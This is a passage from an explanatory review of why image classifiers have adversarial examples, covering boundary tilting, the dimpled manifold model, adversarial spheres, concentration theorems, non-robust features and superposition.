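However, the formula gives only how far an attacker can shift the total, not how far the total must move to reach the boundary. In the grey example, the weights have an average size of 1 under both rules, so an attacker can shift either total by up to 3,072ε. But to reach the boundary, the total must move by 768 under the brightness rule and by only 7.68 under the chequerboard rule.

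Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the same objection in general form. When n grows, w · x grows too, so the attacker's gain need not grow relative to it. They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, 51 times as many, and adding a little noise. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap to the data, on each size, and both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either one on 99% of the test digits took a change equivalent to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions did not help the attacker.

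They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with static in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class learned to ignore the left half and add up the pixels in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and then a person would also call the image halfway between the classes.

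Whether higher dimension helps the attacker seems to depend on the weights. If they follow the real difference between the classes, as in the brightness rule, the distance the attacker must cover grows as fast as the attacker's gain. If they are nearly random relative to that difference, the distance grows only with √n while the gain grows with n. The linear account explains how an attacker exploits such weights, but not why a network would learn them. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out that a deep network can represent functions that resist attack, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one.

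### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is about the angle of the boundary. They start from the flat boundary exactly midway between the average images of two classes, which they treat as the least vulnerable one. Any other flat boundary through the same midpoint is tilted away from it by some angle δ, and its distance from each average image is

(half the distance between the averages) × cos δ

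Half the distance between the two greys is 13.9. The brightness rule has no tilt (δ = 0), so its boundary is the full 13.9 from each grey. A tilt of 60 degrees would reduce that distance to 6.9, and the chequerboard rule's tilt of 89.4 degrees reduces it to 0.14.

Tilting the boundary a lot reduces accuracy only slightly if the images hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin give an example with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. If the images don't vary in that direction at all, no label changes, and neither the training loss nor the test accuracy shows that the boundary is now almost touching the data.

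To see when training produces such a tilt, they returned to the half-static images and replaced 5% of them with pure static, whose labels no classifier could meaningfully learn. A soft-margin SVM, which may leave some training images on the wrong side, had a training error of 2.2% and a tilt of about 3 degrees. A hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training image correctly, reached 0% by tilting strongly. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like fine noise, as they do for deep networks. The two SVMs differed in this way even though both were linear, were trained on the same data and labelled the whole space.

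On the real 3s and 7s, they trained SVMs at seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a classifier fits its training data. The tilt rose from about 4 degrees at the strongest level to about 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, so a moderate tilt can be worth accepting for better accuracy.

This is a published parallel to the two grey rules, and it adds a cause. Tanay and Griffin blame the strongest adversarial examples on overfitting, but it is less clear that this explanation carries over to deep networks. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, their ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy went from 93.81% to 93.87% on unaltered images and stayed at 0.00% under attack. On SVHN, accuracy under attack fell from 2.66% to 1.52%. Ordinary networks also had much smaller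 gaps between training and test accuracy than the robust ones, so if they overfit, it must be in a way that normal test images don't reveal.

### Boundaries that cling to the images

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extend the idea to curved boundaries. They trained a small network on red and blue points arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The network's boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between the red and blue squares.

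They describe training as two phases. In the first, the boundary starts in a random position, perhaps well above the sheet. Points on the wrong side pull it towards them and points on the right side have little effect, so it quickly moves in until it lies close to the sheet. In the second, it develops shallow dimples that put each cluster on its correct side. Shallow dimples are easier to learn than walls, but they only work if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet.

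In this picture the sheet stands for the data manifold. An attacker who wants a cat labeled as guacamole (Shamir's example) can take a tiny step straight up or down instead of traveling along the sheet. The step crosses the boundary into a vast space of images that the network labels as guacamole although they look nothing like it. This is very close to Roos's idea. It also explains why the perturbations look like noise, since the step doesn't follow any of the directions in which real images differ. On this view, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which moves the boundary farther from the sheet, but the network still labels everything above and below it.

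Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold of real images with an autoencoder and split each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was much larger and was almost enough to change the label on its own. The part along the manifold had almost no effect on the network but was visually meaningful. For instance, when the attack turned an 8 into a 2, this part darkened the strokes that close the two loops.

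These measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Shamir and colleagues say that the manifold typically has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the input space. A perturbation in a random direction would then have only about 32% to 10% of its length along the manifold, so we would expect perturbations to be mostly perpendicular to it with or without dimples. They also found that attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger changes, but an attacker with so many fewer directions available would generally need larger changes anyway.

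The clinging phase has similar problems. Shamir and colleagues could draw it only for synthetic data in two and three dimensions. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few passes through the data, but it was already quite small before training began. In high dimensions a random boundary may be close to the images from the start, which would leave less for clinging to explain. Shamir and colleagues name transfer between different networks as the main problem their model leaves open. They consider the model compatible with the rival view that perturbations contain faint but real information about the classes, known as non-robust features.

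Neither dimples nor tilting off the manifold can explain adversarial examples that lie on the manifold, such as those in a toy problem with two concentric spheres.

### Directions that the training data leave free

These accounts suggest a weaker form of Roos's argument that rests on the narrower version of step 2. If training constrains labels only loosely in the directions that lead off the data manifold, the boundary can pass very close to real images, and ordinary training often allows this. Tilting and dimples are two ways this could happen. The linear account supports this weaker form less directly, by showing how an attacker can combine small movements in all the loosely constrained directions.

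The grey example shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose a developer trains a linear classifier on the two greys by gradient descent, starting from small random weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is the classifier's error multiplied by the corresponding pixel value. In a uniform image all the pixel values are equal, so each training step changes all 3,072 weights by the same amount. Training therefore never removes the random differences between the weights, which do not depend on the greys.

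The harm done by these random differences depends on their size. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, and training stops when the classifier is 99% confident about both greys, an attacker needs a change of about 0.10 per value instead of 0.25. If the starting weights are ten times larger, a change of about 0.01 is enough. A penalty on large weights would gradually shrink the random differences, which is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's findings on regularisation. So a free direction makes a close boundary possible, but how close it gets depends on other choices in training.

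Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculate how little of the space that matters for robustness the training data cover. That space is a tube around the manifold of real images, containing every point within the attacker's reach. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole input space, even if the manifold has few. Suppose the training images are just dense enough that every point of a flat manifold is within some distance of one of them, and training fixes the labels within that same distance of each training image. Every real image is then classified correctly. Yet by their formula, for a 20-dimensional manifold in a 3,072-dimensional input space, training fixes the labels in less than one part in 10¹⁹ of the tube's volume.

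This supports the weaker argument well, though the theorem treats everything outside the covered part as arbitrary. But real networks generalise, and some adversarially trained ones resist most attacks on images they have never seen.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, does much better. Its regions extend far in the directions perpendicular to a densely sampled manifold, which are the directions attackers use. In one setting, a learner that is guaranteed to be right only within a fixed distance of each training image needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples for the same robustness, where k is the dimension of the manifold (1,024 times as many for k = 20). A nearest-neighbour classifier labels the entire input space and has no null class. Unlike the classifier in Yang's proof, it needs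 only a finite set of examples, although the number still grows exponentially with k.

A boundary can lie very close to an image even if random perturbations rarely cross it. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For a typical pair, their attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these vulnerable images. When the perturbations were up to five times as long as the successful attack, only 2.6% of the images were ever misclassified. At up to ten times the length, 41% were misclassified at least once. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share at ten times the length was 2.5%.

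Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and perturbations up to ten times the distance to the boundary, that chance is about one in 65 million per attempt. The 41% is far higher than a flat boundary would produce, so either the real boundaries bend or the attacks missed some closer crossings. But random perturbations near the image cause errors so rarely that ordinary test photographs and added noise would do little to push a network's boundary away.

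Adversarial training does apply that pressure, but mainly around the images it uses. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood their attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images, although it chose among the same ten classes in both cases.

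## Two concentric spheres, where adversarial examples are valid inputs

The dimpled manifold model and the weaker form of Roos's argument both place adversarial examples just off the data manifold, where training does little to constrain the labels. If networks make the same kind of error on the manifold itself, the lack of training data off the manifold cannot be the whole explanation. This is hard to check with photographs, because nobody has a formula for the set of natural images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, avoids this problem by using an invented dataset with an exact formula.

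### Errors that stay on the sphere

Each input is a point in 500 dimensions. The first class is a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the second is a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Points are uniformly distributed over each sphere. A simple rule classifies every input correctly by checking whether its distance from the origin is below 1.15. This rule labels the entire space, and its boundary is 0.15 from every input.

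Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on the same sphere and its correct label never changed. They still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

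These errors are valid inputs. The correct answer is "inner", so a network that answered "neither" would also be wrong.

Two details limit the parallel with images. A change of 0.18 is 18% of the input's length, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows a change of only about 6% of a mid-grey image's length. The spheres are also very thinly sampled, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out. About 25 million of the training points were on the inner sphere, but in 500 dimensions the closest of them to a new point on that sphere is typically about 1.2 away, which is more than the radius. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, their search found no errors.

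### Right on average, wrong along the axes

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Gilmer and colleagues built one whose hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it answers "outer" whenever

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where z₁ to z₅₀₀ are the point's coordinates and the α's depend on the learned weights. The network is perfect if every α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Trained on 50 million points, it met this condition. Trained on one million, it got well over half of the α's wrong, though its estimated error rate was still 10⁻¹¹ or lower.

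Suppose that half the α's are 0.5 and the other half 1.1, so all 500 are outside the correct range. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of axes, so its total is close to 0.8, and the network correctly classifies it as inner. A total of 1 is about ten standard deviations above the average for random points. But an attacker can shift squared length from the 0.5 axes to the 1.1 axes without leaving the sphere, and moving the point by about 0.36 in this way brings the total to 1.

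Ordinary training doesn't reliably remove such errors. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network with all its α's correct and continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. The loss falls when the network becomes more confident on typical points, which it can do by moving some α's out of range. So the looseness described in step 2 can also cause errors on the manifold.

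### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues then proved that even a small error rate forces errors to be close to most points. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For an accuracy of 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 2.33/√500, or 0.10.

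On an ordinary globe, errors covering 1% of the surface could all lie in a small cap around the north pole, about 1.4 radii from the average point. In 500 dimensions, nearly the whole surface is close to the equator, because a point's height above or below it is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, of the radius. A cap covering 1% of the surface has to reach down to within about 0.10 radii of the equator. Errors covering the same area in any other shape would be even closer to the average point.

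At an error rate of one in 10 million, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that Gilmer and colleagues measured. Raising the limit to 0.4 would require an error rate of roughly 10⁻²⁰. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit for that rate.

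The theorem concerns only the sphere, so it holds whatever the classifier does with the rest of the space. It also holds for a classifier with a null class, provided refusing a valid input counts as an error. A null class could still help by turning "outer" errors into refusals.

However, the limit is tight only because the sphere has nearly as many dimensions as the space around it. On a 20-dimensional sphere, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance of about half the radius, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the set of photographs in a CIFAR-10 class has only 10 to 20 dimensions. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were an average of only 1.3 away. The geometry of MNIST would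 therefore allow errors about five times farther away than this network's.

Errors on the spheres are avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier that uses distances between points. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one, so a threshold slightly above 1.41 separates the spheres.

### Attacks along the manifold of real images

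In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele looked for both kinds of adversarial example in images. They generated one dataset, FONTS, with a formula that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, so they knew its manifold exactly. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold of each class with a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into an image.

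They first ran ordinary attacks at ε = 0.3 and found the nearest point on the manifold to each adversarial image. On FONTS this was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold. As with Shamir's measurements, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a given letter in a given typeface can vary in only about six ways. Even a random perturbation of its 784 pixels would have only about 9% of its length along the manifold.

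The second attack changes the short list of numbers instead of the pixels. The results look like plausible variants of the original, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Each class has its own generative network, which is meant to keep the correct label from changing. These on-manifold examples exist on all four datasets, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Outside FONTS, it is also less certain that they lie on the true manifold, because the generative networks sometimes produce images that are not quite on it, and most of the faces were not very realistic.

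Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the training set grew, the test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except on networks with adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a test set measures. Ordinary adversarial examples must have some other cause, since more data of the same kind did not reduce them.

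### When half the cube is close to everything

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied similar geometry to the whole cube of possible images. Of all the theoretical results, this comes closest to Roos's argument, because it begins with a full partition:

1. Choose a class whose decision region fills at most half the cube. The other regions together fill at least half.
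2. In a cube with many dimensions, nearly every point is close to any set that fills half of it. The share of points farther than ε from such a set is at most exp(−πε²) / (2πε).
3. Images of the chosen class are safe only if they are among these distant points. If the class is nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform noise, the share of its images that are safe is at most U times larger.

A random image of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of another label, with a probability of at least

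1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version uses the exponent as corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The distance ε is the total distance in the cube, not a limit per pixel. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows a total distance of at most 1.74, and at that distance about seven points in a million are safe. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises this line of work as the claim that in any partition into a few sizeable sets, most points will have a neighbour in a different set.

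This is correct for static, and it explains why the brightness rule's boundary is so close to nearly all static. The theorem doesn't apply to the two plain greys because their density U is infinite.

The guarantee disappears long before that extreme. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a class's images stays within half of its possible range, the class fits into 1/2³⁰⁷² of the CIFAR-10 cube's volume. U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening a thin manifold by adding noise to each pixel, but a small amount of noise would leave it far too thin for the guarantee to apply at small distances.

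The theorem also implies little about attacks that limit the change to each pixel, which are the usual kind. A classifier that depends only on whether one particular pixel is dark or bright divides the cube in half. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can change its label for only about 6% of images of static.

Shafahi and colleagues assume that the classifier labels every point. They say that a classifier with a "don't know" class might escape the guarantee, because its ordinary classes could then occupy a very small part of the cube, but that an attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region. Strictly, the theorem still applies if "don't know" counts as another label, but the nearby change of label it guarantees may then be to "don't know" rather than to a wrong class.

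### Images that occupy almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the density assumption around. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a set whose volume is at most

C · exp(−nε)

where n is the number of dimensions, ε is the distance the classifier can withstand and C is the volume of the class's decision region. The points safely inside a region are those more than ε from its edge, and in high dimensions trimming even a thin layer from a region removes almost all of its volume.

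A small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the sets to be more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. As in Yang's theorem, a robust classifier then exists and can label the whole cube, though the proof does not show how to learn it from examples.

This does not contradict Shafahi's theorem, which covers classes that spread out widely. The theorem's relevance to real images depends on whether their classes spread out this way. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limit on robustness from image collections and concluded that this geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. A sharper estimate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) puts the best possible robustness on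 CIFAR-10 above 93.7% for a budget of 8/255, while the leading network reaches 73.71%. The estimate allows for classifiers that nobody may be able to train, but it implies that unavoidable geometry accounts for little of the vulnerability.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both the assumption and the prediction on larger images. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and synthetic pictures that a classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators.

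To check the assumption, they drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides aligned with the directions in which the images vary. For seed images of 96 by 96 pixels, the average box filled about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰ of a unit cube. This figure is rough because they had to generate 100 altered copies of each photograph to get enough images, but the margin is very large. With boxes this small, Shafahi's bound guarantees adversarial examples only when the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds 0.9. Two images of random static differ by only 0.17, and typical attacks need between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

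They then trained 192 networks, some with adversarial training or other defences, on versions of the images from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Larger images were consistently easier to attack, although the theorem no longer predicted this. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell as image size increased, by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for images from the generators.

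This change is measured per pixel value. The total distance in the cube grew, for example from about 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds, but much more slowly than the images did.

A classifier could avoid this loss of robustness at high resolution by averaging each 256-by-256 image down to 64 by 64 and then applying the smaller network. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel value as against the smaller network alone. The classifier would lose some fine detail and perhaps some accuracy. Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged, although ordinary networks became easier to fool. The 2026 trend therefore seems to reflect what networks learn from large images rather than a limit on all classifiers, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave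 the cause open.

Their targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, are directly relevant to step 4. On average, these needed about two to four times the mean squared change of attacks that accepted any wrong class, or 1.5 to 2 times the distance. So most of the classes come close to a real image, not just one neighbouring class.

### Whether empty regions are necessary

Adversarial examples also occur among valid inputs, as the spheres and the altered typefaces show, so forced labelling of empty regions cannot be their only cause. A network that rejected everything off the manifold could still make these errors. But forced labelling may be the main cause of the small-perturbation examples that researchers usually study, though only in the sense that the network has to label the space just off the manifold and its training images do not determine which labels it should give.

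The cleanest evidence for this comes from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, who trained networks to separate two circles in a plane, with radii of 1 and 3, using 1,000 points from each. Neighbouring points were so close together that there was hardly any room for errors on the circles themselves. As the researchers added dimensions in which every training point had the coordinate 0, the networks became steadily easier to attack, even though the classes, the samples and the gap between the circles stayed the same. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. They show that unused dimensions do not affect accuracy on ordinary data but make attacks off the manifold easier.

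As with the two greys, training does not change the random starting weights in these directions, because a weight's derivative is 0 when its input is always 0.

Even here, having to choose a label was not enough to cause these errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell gave the networks' adversarial examples to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which also had to assign every point to one of the two circles. It classified nearly all of them correctly, however many dimensions they had added.

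## Training on adversarial images with their wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks only on adversarial images with their wrong labels, and the networks classified many ordinary photographs correctly. This is the strongest evidence that the wrong label is often more than an accident. In the experiment with two circles, the labels just off the data depended on random starting weights that training never changed. If the wrong labels of adversarial photographs were accidents of the same kind, they would carry no information about the classes they name, and a network trained only on those images and labels would be useless on ordinary photographs.

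### Agreement on the wrong answer

An earlier result had suggested the same thing. Goodfellow and colleagues gave two simpler classifiers adversarial MNIST digits that had fooled a maxout network. Softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network for 54.6% of them, and a radial basis function network did so for 16.0%. Much of this gap exists because the radial basis function network misclassified fewer of the images. When softmax regression was wrong, it agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and when the radial basis function network was wrong, it agreed 54.3% of the time.

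If the classifiers picked among the nine wrong digits independently and evenly, they would agree 11% of the time. Somewhat more agreement is expected, because a classifier that misreads a 4 is more likely to answer 9 than 0. But 84.6% agreement is hard to explain if the labels depend on random starting weights, since the two classifiers had different designs and shared no starting weights. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that both resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same training set.

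Agreement alone doesn't show that the wrong label is informative, though. Two classifiers could share a bias that comes from their training method and is unrelated to how a 4 differs from a 9.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

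E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if some of this correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Both rules for telling dark grey from light grey are useful features, each with a correlation of 1 after scaling. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower the correlation to about 0.87 for the brightness rule, which is robust, and to about −11.5 for the chequerboard rule, which is non-robust.

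Ilyas and colleagues propose that ordinary photographs contain many useful, non-robust features. Training with cross-entropy loss encourages a network to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. On this view, a network that classifies an altered photograph of a dog as a cat is responding to a faint pattern that is more common in photographs of cats.

### How the relabelled sets were made

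The test of this idea has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph. In one version, the target is random. In the other, it is fixed by the true class, for example the next class on the list, so that every cat's target is "deer" and every dog's is "frog".
3. Alter each photograph slightly until the network assigns it to the target. On CIFAR-10, the total change was at most 0.5, or typically about two of the 255 brightness steps per value.
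4. Label each altered photograph with its target and train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, practically every label in the fixed-target set is wrong. The new networks nevertheless had the following accuracy on the ordinary test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
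| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of each image is unrelated to its label, so the new network has to learn from the perturbations. If these were a meaningless code for each class, the network could learn the code, but this would not help at test time, because ordinary photographs don't contain it. Since the network does better than guessing, the perturbations towards "cat" must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

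Fixed targets make the test harder because the visible animal now predicts the training label perfectly, but that association is wrong for the test photographs. A network that learned from visible shapes would label every cat a deer and have near-zero accuracy. The trained network reached 43.7%, so it must often have used the faint pattern instead of the visible animal.

This kind of training would fail on the two greys if a developer attacked the chequerboard rule. The dark grey would get a faint chequerboard and the label B, and the light grey would get the reverse pattern and the label A. A new linear classifier trained on this pair would learn mainly that dark means B, because the greys differ far more in brightness than in pattern. It would then get both clean greys wrong.

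The chequerboard rule meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature only because it mixes brightness, which is useful, with a pattern irrelevant to the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that the definition allows such mixtures. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that networks trained with fixed targets would have failed if the features had been mixtures like this. That seems right, and it makes the experiment better evidence than the definition would suggest.

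Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. To replace each image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. A network trained normally on these new images was somewhat robust. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they measured a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the new images still contain non-robust features.

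### Objections and replies

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several comments on the paper published in the online journal Distill, questioned the result for random targets. An attack towards "frog" may also make the picture very slightly greener or change its broad shapes, and people use these features too. When the targets are random, the picture's original content doesn't predict its label, so a network can learn from such faint cues. Goh tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. After training on the fixed-target set, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the lower figure of 43.7% for that set is sounder evidence.

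Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not necessary. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to relabel the training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabeled, leaving the images unaltered and keeping the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, which the second partly reconstructs.

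Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but deny that it is a rival explanation. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a new network trained on that wrong label can learn the same association. The association helps on test photographs only because real frogs are often green. Learning from the first network's errors would not have helped if they had depended on patterns unrelated to the real classes.

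Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that useless errors of this kind also exist. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starting weights, to keep the correct label. In symbols, he looked for the image x′ within the budget that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack, fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target and y is the true class. At 8/255, these images fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. The figures for ordinary projected gradient descent were 99.6% and 52.1%.

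Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his images. The new network classified 2.5% of the test photographs correctly and labeled 75.9% as the next class, so it had learned from the visible objects, not the perturbations. The labels of these adversarial images do look like accidents of one network. Such images exist within the usual limit on perturbation size for nearly every photograph, as one would expect if training left many directions unconstrained.

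His control also weakens the original result a little. With ordinary attacks at 8/255, the new network classified 23.7% of the test photographs by the perturbation and 40.4% by the visible object. When he limited the total change to 2.5 instead, it classified 33.2% by the perturbation and 27.3% by the visible object. The perturbations do contain real information, but whether a network relies on it more than on the visible object depends on the attack.

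In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say that they never meant to rule out bugs, and a footnote in the original paper does allow for other causes. They claim that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They add that Nakkiran's images do not fool other networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which supports their view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same features. In the original study, the network designs that learned most from the fixed-target images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

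### How many are accidents

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial image is. They attacked one network and tested the altered images on four others of the same design with different starting weights. Their score compares the four networks' average output on the original and altered images. It is 0 if the output is the same, and 1 if it differs as much as it does between real photographs of the two classes.

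On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, many of the successful images at small budgets scored close to 0, while most at larger budgets scored much higher. Accidental errors therefore often seem to be the nearest ones, and an attacker with a larger budget usually ends up changing features that the networks share. Adversarially trained networks resisted accidental errors particularly well, and it took a budget of about 32/255 to change their shared features substantially.

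The two kinds of adversarial image also responded differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which the networks had seen in training. At 16/255, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

The score counts anything the networks have in common as a feature of the data, including quirks of their shared design. This may be a problem, because *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without class labels, can hardly use the non-robust features, and that adversarial examples transfer poorly between different training methods. The paper therefore calls these features shortcuts. They can still carry information, since networks trained on the relabelled images did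 classify real photographs, but that information may be of little use outside ordinary classification.

### Many features in few dimensions

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain useful patterns, but not how a network comes to be so sensitive to them. Recent work looks for the cause in superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. In 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so 100 features have to overlap. If h is the layer's output, a_i the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, then reading off feature j gives

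v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all i other than j

This sum, called interference, usually stays small because most features are absent from any one image. But an attacker can make it large. Two random directions in 20 dimensions overlap by about 0.18 on average, so changing each of the 99 other features by 0.05, always in the direction that helps, can raise the reading by about 99 × 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9. That is almost as much as if feature j had appeared at full strength. In the linear explanation, small changes to many pixels add up in the same way.

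*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks represented more of them and were easier to attack. Under one of the attacks, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder could rebuild a layer's outputs from a few directions at a time. The autoencoder did better on more robust networks. This fits the theory, but the outputs of robust networks might also be easier to rebuild because those networks discard fine detail.

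In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which every possible input has a correct label. Each class has its own group of input values, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes the logits.

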